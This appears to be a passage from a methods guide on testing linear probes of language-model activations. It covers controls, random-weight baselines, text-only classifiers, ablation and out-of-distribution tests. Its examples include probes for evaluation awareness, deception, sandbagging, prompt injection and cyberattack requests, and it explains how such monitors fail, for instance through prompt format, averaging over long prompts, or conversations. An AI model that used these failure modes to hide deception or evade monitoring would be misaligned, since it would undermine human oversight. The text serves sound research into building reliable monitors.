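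Researchers who shuffle many times also need to decide how large a gap must be to count. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* compares its 100 runs with probes fitted on shuffled labels, and requires both a significant difference and a margin of 5%. The margin is based on a natural control, tokens that come before the error. "These dogs likes to jump" is still grammatical at "dogs", so a probe on that token should detect no error. The gaps at such positions ranged from −2.62% to +1.65%. Without a margin, almost any gap would become significant after enough runs, because each run only draws another subset of the same sentences.

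Shuffling item by item is a poor test of memorisation, because memorising the fitting items doesn't help on new ones. Memorisation pays off only if something recurs, such as a word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a control on this fact. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. The test sentences were new but contained mostly familiar words, so a probe could score well by identifying the word and remembering its meaningless tag. They defined selectivity as

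$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are indistinguishable on the real task, but the largest one could have got most of its score by memorizing. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. The first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

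#### An objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the advice to prefer selective probes. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between the label *T* and the activation *R*:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

*H(T)* is the uncertainty about the label, *H(T | R)* is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known, and $H_q$ is the probe's average log loss. That loss cannot be lower than *H(T | R)*, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, it is a "false dichotomy" to ask whether the activations encode the property or the probe learned the task. Another objection to control tasks is that their ideal solver is a look-up table. Maximising selectivity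 therefore favours probes that memorise badly, although knowing a language is partly a matter of memory.

They also prove that if different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does, because one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. In the hypothetical study, anyone who can tell from a prompt whether the concept is present therefore already knows that the activations contain this information.

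Two things survive the objection. One is the need for a baseline, which Pimentel and colleagues accept. They replace selectivity with the gain over a simplified version of the activation, *c(R)*:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

The baseline gave every word one fixed vector regardless of context. For parts of speech, the language model BERT showed a gain over it in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was at most 12% of the total uncertainty. A probe can also still test how easy the information is to extract, which the theorem does not cover. A linear probe shows that a weighted sum is enough. A probe is therefore needed to show that a concept is linearly decodable, and more so than from a baseline, but not to show that the activations contain information about it.

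#### Fitting the control to the likely cue

A useful control task imitates the cue that the probe would most easily exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used greedy decoding and a single seed. They had a model reason step by step, copied the activation at each generated token into a second run that had to answer immediately, and labelled the activation by whether that run answered correctly. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting the token's position.

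They therefore built two controls. In the first, all activations at the same position shared one random label, which a probe could learn only by decoding the position. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position, so a probe could learn only the success rate at each position. On an 8B Llama model, averaged over 25 tasks, the real probe had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 for the first control and 0.552 for the second. Shuffling the labels across all positions would have given about 0.5 and hidden the effect of position.

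The second control also mixes the labels of easy and hard questions. Some of the remaining 0.284 gap may therefore come from the probe detecting easy questions. Comparing only activations from the same question would rule that out, much as *A Heckler in the Hidden State* compares only attempts at the same problem.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Activity in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the standard analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a counterpart for language models, using an untrained BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. It averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence, then correlated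 the main directions of variation in each layer with the sentiment label. Many correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than guessing on held-out sentences.

The paper notes that the correlations would probably not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. The probe instead succeeds because even a random network gives "excellent" and "awful" different vectors, and averaging over tokens keeps an approximate record of which words the sentence contained. A linear probe can learn to weight those words.

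The remedy is to run the whole pipeline on *B* copies of the network with fresh random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained model's score and $T_b$ the score of copy *b*, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}]}{B + 1}$$

If training made no difference, the trained model's score would be equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 scores. With 20 random networks, the chance that it ranks first is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just enough for a p-value below 0.05. If even one random network scores as well, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095. Testing many layers separately requires more networks. With 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, so each layer needs a p-value below 0.0042 and at least 239 random networks.

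*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks with 100 random networks each:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers were significantly better. The others may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the word vectors that enter the network.
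- **Latitude and longitude of place names.** Here the random copies of Pythia-160M kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

The first two tests measure what training adds to an untrained network, while the third measures what the layers add to trained word vectors. A paper has to state which weights it randomised, because the two comparisons can give different results.

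#### A null that everything passes

A control can also be too easy to beat. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) tested whether the activations of small networks trained to solve differential equations encoded 25 physical quantities, such as the slope of the solution. Each network takes a position and a time and returns the solution there. The control shuffled each quantity's values across positions and times, and all 25 quantities beat it by more than five standard deviations. But shuffling destroys a quantity's smoothness. Almost any network of this type computes smooth functions, so its activations will correlate much better with a smooth quantity than with a scrambled one.

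A harder comparison used 20 other networks, five untrained and 15 trained on different equations. Only 16 of the 25 quantities had a probe score above the 95th percentile of the scores from these networks. For the heat equation, whose solution is a smooth bump, probes were almost perfect on every network, including the untrained ones. The heat network had learned its equation, with an error of 0.1%, but the quantities were too easy to predict for probe scores to show any effect of training. For the Burgers equation, whose solution forms a shock, a probe explained 66% of the variance in the diffusion term, compared with 7% at the 95th percentile of the other networks.

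Prompts written from templates create the same problem. Suppose the hypothetical study has 40 templates with ten fillings each, every template has one label, and the probe gives fillings of the same template nearly identical scores. Shuffling the 400 labels individually gives control AUROCs with a standard deviation of 0.029. Shuffling labels between whole templates gives about 0.092, because there are effectively only 20 positive and 20 negative cases. An AUROC of 0.62 is four standard deviations above 0.5 with the individual shuffle, but only 1.3 with the template shuffle. When examples are grouped like this, the shuffle should move the labels of each group together.

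### Classifiers that see only the text

A bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word appears in a prompt and ignores word order. It needs no language model and takes seconds to fit. If it separates the two classes almost perfectly, a probe could do the same by detecting word choice.

Noël applied this check to the 400 prompts that several studies of evaluation awareness had used for scoring. A classifier using 725 word counts reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. It averaged 0.515 with shuffled labels, and prompt length alone gave 0.595. The prompts labelled as tests are artificial multiple-choice questions, marked by words such as "choice" and "would", while the others are real user requests, marked by words such as "write" and "message". The check also gave 0.993 on a set of harmful and harmless instructions used to study refusal.

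The comparison shows that any direction related to the format of a prompt will score well on this set, so a high score is weak evidence that the model represents being tested. It doesn't show that counting words beats probing, because the word classifier was trained on the scoring labels, whereas the probe directions came from a separate set of prompts.

A high score from a text baseline matters more for some concepts than for others. Certain words are part of what makes a message spam, so it would be unsurprising if counting them worked. But a probe for deception or evaluation awareness is supposed to detect something beyond the wording. If a text classifier also scores well on one of these concepts, researchers can rewrite the prompts until its score drops close to 0.5, for example by using the same words in both classes, or fit a new probe on data in which format and concept vary separately.

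Because of Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, the baseline text classifier has to be too simple to learn the concept itself. A large language model given the prompts could recover almost any concept from them, and its success wouldn't count against the probe.

### Taking the best of many layers

Many studies fit a probe at every layer and report the highest score. Even if every probe is uninformative, the highest of many scores will be above 0.5. If an uninformative probe's score has a standard deviation of 0.029, the best of ten independent layers would average about 0.545, and the best of 30 about 0.56. Neighbouring layers are similar, so 30 layers are usually equivalent to fewer than 30 independent ones. In the larger of the two studies that Noël reanalysed, the effective number of independent layers ranged from 4 to 44.5 across 15 models.

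This correction can undermine a modest AUROC, though not one of 0.85. Oladri and colleagues' best layer averaged 0.608. If they subtracted each split's AUROC from 1 whenever it fell below 0.5, a probe that guesses at random would average about 0.57 on test sets of 40 problems, even before any choice of layer. Much of the 0.108 by which their score exceeds 0.5 could then be an artefact.

Researchers can choose the layer on separate data or repeat the choice in the control. In the second case, they compute the score at every layer for each shuffle or random network, keep the best, and compare the best real score with these best control scores. This avoids the Bonferroni correction because there is only one test. The choice of layer sometimes hardly matters. Mehrafarin and Konstas reported the middle of the three layers they tried, and its score was within 0.003 of the best.

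#### A direction without content

Noël combined the layer choice with a control for the direction itself. One of the published methods builds its direction from 204 questions, each in two versions that differ in the answer letter. It takes the difference between the activations of the two versions, *a* and *b*, and averages over the questions. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

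The resulting direction uses the same prompts, method and layers, but the flips remove its meaning. Noël drew 200 such directions for each of four models under two prompt formats, because the published code contained both formats with no note of which one had produced the results. The score is again the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 in any layer.

The directions without content had average scores between 70% and 116% of the published scores. These averages exceeded the published scores in two of the eight cases, both for Qwen2.5-7B, which had a published score of 0.190 and control averages of 0.203 and 0.220. Only one model's published score beat its control by two standard deviations in the first format, and two other models' scores did in the second.

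A meaningless direction can score this well because the two groups of prompts differ in so many ways. Let δ be the difference between their mean activations and Σ the covariance of the activations within a group. For a random direction, the expected squared distance between the groups, in standard deviations, is about

$$\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

If the groups differed along only one typical direction out of several thousand, this ratio would be tiny. Noël measured ratios a hundred to a thousand times larger. The formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 for a random direction at a single layer, and the observed average was 0.599. Taking the best layer raises this average further.

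These controls do not overturn every published result. The larger study reported a correlation of 0.600 between model size and evaluation awareness. The layer correction removed about 30% of the typical score, but it did so at all model sizes, and the correlation fell only to 0.561. Noël could not run the direction control on that study because it would have required the original prompts and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters.

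### Decodable does not mean used

A probe that beats all these controls shows that the concept is decodable from the activations and that training helped to put it there, but not that the model uses it. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments, one probe per task could predict which activations would lead to a correct answer. They also built a direction for each question from its own successful and unsuccessful activations, and turning the model's activation towards it raised accuracy from 46% to 85%. This method can't answer new questions, because building the direction requires knowing the answer. When they used the average of the directions over a whole task instead, average accuracy stayed at 46%, even though a single probe could predict success across that task.

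The usual test of use is ablation. Researchers take the probe's direction, scaled to length one as $\hat w$, and remove it from the activation while the model runs:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

If the model then does worse at its task, they conclude that it was using the concept, and if nothing changes, that it wasn't.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information is still in the activations. Jiang trained small models on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After removing the direction, Jiang fitted a new probe on the altered activations. Probe accuracy on the bracket task was 1.000 both before and after the removal, and on the odd-ones task it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after.

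As a toy example, suppose the model stores a fact *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe happens to read the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the second without any loss. The model's performance collapses if the model also reads the first copy but doesn't change if it reads the second, even though in both cases the model needs *y* and *y* is still available.

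Jiang's replacement removes one probe direction after another until no linear probe can detect the concept, then deletes all of those directions together. Deleting dozens of directions itself damages the model, so the control deletes the same number of random directions. The figures below show the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost.

| Task and model | Directions removed | Probe directions | Random directions |
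|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, small transformer | about 96 of 128 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 32 of 128 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 100 of 128 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Odd or even, Pythia-160M after fine-tuning | 256 of 768 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

Deleting single directions had lowered the models' performance on the odd-or-even task by at most 4.9%, which looked like evidence that they didn't use the information. The third row shows that deleting any 100 of the 128 directions does serious harm, which is why the random comparison matters.

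The method removes only what a linear probe can read. In the larger pretrained models, the search ran out of budget before the probe reached chance in 12 of 16 cases. The deleted directions may also carry other information that the model needs, and a comparison with random directions doesn't rule this out. Still, refitting the probe after an ablation takes only one extra fit, and without it readers can't interpret the ablation result.

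The choice of layer also affects ablation results. In one four-layer model, the bracket probe scored perfectly at two neighbouring layers, but removing its direction reduced the model's performance by 12% to 14% at one layer and had no effect at the other. If a script selects the layer with the best probe score, its tie-breaking rule determines whether the model appears to use the concept.

### Four ways for a finding to fail

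*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such problems into four types. The examples here apply them to the hypothetical study.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The score varies with the data, seeds or settings, or the analysis leaves out a correction for many tests | The best of 32 layers, with no correction |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | The model encodes the concept in a way that no linear probe can read well |
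| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different directions both give 0.85, and the paper presents one as "the" direction |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The number measures something other than the claim | The paper measures decodability and concludes that the model uses the concept |

The random BERT combines the first and last types. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest problem because more data doesn't reduce it. In the paper's smallest example, two internal units *A* and *B* both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation that mentions only *A* predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only *B*. Researchers have to intervene to find out that both units matter, for example by setting *A* to 1 when the input is 0. If they can't intervene, they should report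 every explanation that fits.

The paper exempts exploratory work from these requirements because its purpose is to generate hypotheses rather than test them. That is reasonable as long as the write-up presents the work as exploratory. Someone who scans 32 layers and reports that layer 14 looks promising doesn't need 20 random networks as controls, but someone who claims "high confidence" is no longer exploring and must meet the requirements. Patil and colleagues explored first, developing their analysis on six equations. They then fixed five predictions and the margins for success before training networks on three new equations. All five predictions held.

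### The same score on every run

A study can fail every control above and still return the same score when researchers rerun it unchanged. In one version of the hypothetical study, all the prompts with the concept are multiple-choice questions and all the others are ordinary requests. The best of 32 layers gives an AUROC of 0.85, and every rerun gives exactly the same value.

| Control | Result | Why the study fails |
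|---|---|---|
| Control task with one random label per recurring topic | 0.84 | The probe can do almost as well from memory |
| 20 networks with random weights | Three score 0.85 or more, so p = 4/21 = 0.19 | Training may have added nothing |
| Bag of words | 0.99 | The format gives the label away |
| Random directions, best of 32 layers | 0.86 on average | The direction needs no content to score this well |
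| Ablation, then a new probe | The new probe scores 0.85 and the model's answers don't change | The ablation removed nothing, so it can't show use |

A rerun keeps the same labels, weights, prompts and choice of layer, while each control changes or bypasses one of them. For example, once the random BERT's weights are saved, it will predict the sentiment of the same 300 sentences equally well every time.

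Researchers should start with the bag-of-words classifier because it is the easiest control to run. It needs only the prompts and their labels, so they can run it before they load a model, while the prompts are still easy to rewrite.

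## Out-of-distribution tests

In the hypothetical study, all 400 prompts come from one source, so any cue that predicts the label in the fitting prompts, such as length or formality, is also present in the held-out ones. An out-of-distribution test can expose a probe that relies on such a cue. Researchers freeze the fitted probe's weights and score it on data that differ in a specified way. If the score stays high, the cue that changed cannot have produced it.

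### What each kind of shift can rule out

| What changes | Rival explanation that a pass counts against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The probe recognises the vocabulary or facts of one subject | Fit on lies about geography, test on lies about chemistry |
| Format | The layout gives the label away | Fit on multiple-choice questions, test on free-form ones |
| Length | The probe detects how much text there is, or works only when the relevant words fill most of the prompt | Fit on short requests, test on long documents |
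| Language | The probe detects particular words | Fit on English, test on Russian |
| Task | The probe depends on something peculiar to one task, such as which questions are hard | Fit on errors in question answering, test on errors in summaries |
| Deployment setting | The probe exploits the way researchers built their data | Fit on simulated conversations, test on real traffic |

Passing an out-of-distribution test is evidence only about the cues that the shift breaks. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes that detect instructions an attacker has hidden in an email or web page for an AI agent to follow. On six models, they fitted probes on two simulated applications, such as banking and Slack, and tested them on two others. Under the usual evaluation, the probes transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of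 at least 0.97.

But in every application, including the new ones, the injection arrived at a predictable moment and made the text longer, and position and length alone gave AUROCs above 0.9. Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. In the new applications, the probes flagged a median of 70% of these harmless twins.

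Adding clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the fitting data and changing the classifier reduced that figure to 6%. Part of the improvement comes from lower scores overall, since the AUROC for separating attacks from clean twins rose only from 0.90 to 0.92, and the new probe caught 58% of plainly worded attacks, down from 95% with the old one. In the applications used for fitting, the AUROC rose more, from 0.87 to 0.98.

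### Separating format from context

Studies of evaluation awareness usually contrast exam-style benchmark questions with casual user requests, which differ in both format and purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two independently using four groups of prompts, including real user requests that a language model rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Devbunova fitted one probe on the usual contrast and another on all four groups, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation" at layer 24.

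| Prompts | Probe fitted on the usual contrast | Probe fitted on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Free-form openings from a dialogue test set | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Free-form user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe detects layout. Length can't explain its errors, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two groups used to fit it. Tone can't explain them either, because the probe almost never labelled user requests "evaluation" when they were rewritten in formal academic prose without the benchmark layout. The error rate was between 94.3% and 94.6% at every layer reported.

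The second probe's result is weaker evidence than it looks. Devbunova tested the probe on a random fifth of the same four groups, so its 7.2% error rate is in-distribution. The evaluation prompts and the user requests also came from different datasets, so the probe could score well by recognising exam content and dialogue openings. When given 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks that were new to it, the probe labelled none as evaluation. A bare harmful request may contain nothing that reveals a test, or the probe may have learned to recognise the source datasets. Devbunova used a single model and a seed of 42 throughout. Another seed would hardly close the 87-point gap between the two probes, but another source of free-form test questions might change the second probe's result.

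Format also misleads models that are asked directly whether a prompt is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 32 open models judge whether Devbunova's prompts came from an evaluation. Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.508 on Devbunova's prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models recognised benchmark questions as tests, but they nearly always classified the rewritten user requests as tests too.

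### Leaving out whole datasets

Rewriting prompts works when researchers already suspect a particular cue. Leave-one-dataset-out testing needs no such suspicion, only several datasets about the same concept. Fomin (2026) set out the protocol in *When Benchmarks Lie*, adapting an established method from machine learning to probes that detect malicious prompts. With datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, one computes

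$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\, D_i\big)$$

for each *i*, where $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is a probe fitted on every dataset except $D_i$. Each dataset serves once as the test set.

Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and merged two of the datasets for this test. A logistic probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both fitting and testing, but only 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

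Performance drops out of distribution because a prompt's source often reveals its label. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can label all of Enron's emails correctly from their style alone. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its activation 89% of the time. The one-sided datasets don't explain the whole drop, since Fomin found a gap of 12.5 points among five datasets with a better mix of labels.

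The protocol can also show which parts of a probe depend on a single source. Fomin re-expressed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a few active "features" out of many thousands. If a feature has weight $w_j$ in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset *i* is left out, its retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.1 without the Enron emails has a retention of at most 0.05, so the probe was using it mainly because of those emails. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most heavily weighted features were shortcuts.

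None of this requires a random draw, so the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 is as repeatable as the inflated score. Some of the fall may come from differences in scale between probes, however. Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately fitted probes into one AUROC, and a prompt can rank too high merely because its probe gives higher scores in general. The test can also be too lenient. If one collection of jailbreaks is left out while another stays in, the probe is tested on a new source but a familiar kind of attack. Leaving out all jailbreaks is a harder test.

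David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, applied the protocol to 29 datasets and found an AUROC of 0.998 in distribution and 0.918 for the best probe on held-out datasets. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across datasets, compared with 0.01 across cross-validation folds.

### A weak pass and a stronger one

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, fitted a deception probe on a small Qwen model's answers about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. Each subject had 12 facts, with one honest answer and one lie per fact. The AUROC was 1.000 for all six combinations of fitting and test subject.

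All the lies followed the same role-play instruction, and all the honest answers followed a short direct question. The probe could have separated them by detecting the role-play instruction, which was the same whether the lie concerned a capital city or a chemical symbol. The six perfect scores therefore amount to one observation, because they share a template. Nyoma acknowledges the problem and proposes fitting the probe on role-play and testing it on a bluffing game in which the model invents its own lies. Nyoma also reports perfect transfer from English to four other languages. That would rule out English vocabulary as the cue, but not the role-play instruction, which is still recognisable in translation. In a separate experiment that changed both the model family and the way of eliciting lies, the mean AUROC was 0.821. That score is better evidence for a deception probe than the 1.000,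 because the probe could not rely on the template as much.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, ran a more demanding test on a different problem. Their prompts pair eight nouns with eight actions, insert distracting text, and then ask which action was paired with one of the nouns. Their detector flags wrong answers by checking whether a probe agrees with the model's output. They fitted the detector once for each of six models, froze it, and compared its AUROC with that of the model's own confidence on the same shifted data.

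| Change from the fitting data | Mean advantage over the model's confidence | Lowest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.120 | +0.018 |
| New nouns and actions | +0.110 | +0.039 |
| New distracting prose | +0.104 | +0.032 |
| New amount of distracting text | +0.086 | +0.040 |
| New words and prose together | +0.074 | −0.081 |
| New amount and prose together | +0.073 | −0.149 |

The detector's mean AUROC advantage over the model's confidence across the three single shifts is +0.100, with a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.136. Ravulapalli and colleagues computed the interval by resampling whole models, so it includes variation between models. Each single shift changes one thing, so a failure could be traced to that change. The comparison with confidence matters because an AUROC can rise or fall on new data merely because the questions became easier or harder. When two shifts were combined,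 the detector did worse than the model's confidence on one model, OLMoE, where its advantage was smallest to begin with.

This test covers only one artificial task with single-word answers. It supports the claim that the detector still works with new words and distractions in that task. Nyoma's perfect scores, by contrast, could still come from detecting a template rather than deception.

### Why a frozen probe fails on new data

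In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers are, using fitting data that was progressively less similar to the test data. Their score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering of the answers. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 when fitted on the same dataset, 0.46 when fitted on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.35 when fitted only on other tasks. The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no fitting, scored 0.57 in all three cases. On long answers, the probe fell from 0.32 to 0.03 when the test dataset was left out of fitting.

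Three explanations can account for such a drop. The model may not represent the concept on the new data. The probe may have learned a cue that is missing or reversed there. Or the model may represent the concept in both places but along different directions. Researchers can separate these by refitting:

1. Score the frozen probe on the new data.
2. Fit a fresh probe on part of the new data and score it on the rest.
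3. Fit one probe on both datasets together, then score it on held-out items from each and on a third dataset.

| Frozen probe | Fresh probe | Joint probe | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails on the new data | A linear probe can't find the concept there |
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds on all three datasets | The original probe learned a cue, although a shared direction exists |
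| Fails | Succeeds | Does much worse than separate probes | The encoding changes |

The joint probe needs a test on a third dataset because activations have thousands of entries, so the probe can combine two unrelated directions, one for each of the first two datasets. The fresh probe needs its own controls because it may learn a cue specific to the new data. If it fails, the concept could be absent, there could be too few examples, or the concept could be present but not linearly readable.

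Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked when fitted separately on each distribution. They conclude that the information remains but its relation to the activations changes. Their result rules out the information being absent, but it can't establish that the encoding changes, because a learned cue would produce the same pattern.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, fitted a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. In two of these, a model has made an illegal trade and either writes a report about it or answers a follow-up question. The third concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

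| Test data | Frozen probe | Probe refitted on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, follow-up | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The information is therefore present in all three. To find out why the original direction didn't capture it, Yoo and Skapars broke the role-playing activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then searched for a small set of components that would let a probe transfer while still being fitted only on role-playing data. With 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose to about 0.93 for the trading report and 0.83 for sandbagging.

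Removing parts of the role-playing signal uncovered a direction that works elsewhere, which suggests a learned cue, but the search used labels from the test datasets to choose the components. Even if the encodings were unrelated, about half of the 100 components would point the right way by chance, and the search could pick those. To avoid this problem, a second method had a language model read descriptions of the components, without any test data, and pick 19 that seemed likely to generalise. The AUROC rose to 0.881 for the trading report but only to 0.662 for sandbagging. A learned cue is therefore a good explanation for the failure on the trading report, but the failure on sandbagging could still involve a change of encoding.

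#### Scores below 0.5

Natarajan and colleagues' default deception probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on one dataset. It is tempting to read such a score as a sign that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which this reading would be wrong. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the truth and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be tracking either. With a rival they are opposites, and therefore

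$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game by rewarding it. On rival trials, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth. This joint probe also had about twice as many fitting examples, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from separating the two labels. And because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be decoding a copy of the prompt. Even with these caveats, the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model lost the information.

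Refitting a probe for each condition can also exaggerate the differences between conditions. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of its instructions and fitted a new probe for each. AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. One frozen probe, fitted under a separate reference instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, so most of the apparent difference between instructions came from the refitting. But a frozen probe isn't always better. When the model had to work out the bit from a comparison, a frozen direction scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both scores lets readers see whether the activations or the probes differ.

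### Long prompts and conversations at Google DeepMind

A probe can also fail because of how it combines tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. The long harmless prompts had more than 900,000 tokens on average, and the team built the long attack prompts in a similar way. A 90-token attack in a prompt that long gets about a ten-thousandth of the weight in the average score.

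| Probe | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, conversations | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average of tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, also fitted on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
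| Highest-scoring single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |

The window probe was fitted without any long prompts, yet it missed only 3% of the attacks in them. The activations at the attack must therefore have stayed similar enough for the probe to detect, and the averaging had hidden them. Fitting on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but training took 22 times the resources. Taking the highest-scoring tokens reduced the misses further but raised more false alarms, because a very long harmless prompt is more likely to contain a suspicious token.

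Conversations were harder. The window probe missed a quarter of the attacks, even though all the probes had multi-turn examples in their fitting data. Adding examples of a new setting to the fitting data doesn't guarantee that the probe will work there.

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's alarm threshold on validation data and kept it for all the tests. Measuring performance at a fixed threshold is closer to deployment than measuring AUROC, which can stay high even when every score falls below the threshold.

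### A new dataset and a new seed

The same team trained every probe with 100 seeds. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss, instead of the median seed, reduced the test loss by 0.008 on average. Replacing the averaging linear probe with the best design reduced the test loss from 0.064 to 0.025.

The seed for probe training is a nuisance variable, which means it can affect the result but nobody makes a claim about it. Changing the seed doesn't change the data or any cue they contain. Refitting the usual probe under 100 seeds would not have shown Devbunova that it detected layout, because layout separated the two groups each time. The rewritten requests made it possible to test the claim, and the results contradicted it.

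Seeds matter more on unfamiliar data if probe fitting is random. Stacey and colleagues retrained some of their small neural-network probes with five seeds. On one science dataset, the standard deviation of the middle-layer probe's score was 0.03 in distribution and 0.10 after fitting on other tasks. For a final-layer probe fitted on other tasks, the standard deviation was 0.18, and the single seed they originally used gave a score of −0.33, compared with a five-seed mean of −0.02. This is likely because the fitting data barely determine some of the probe's weights, and those weights affect the score more when new data vary in ways the fitting data did not.

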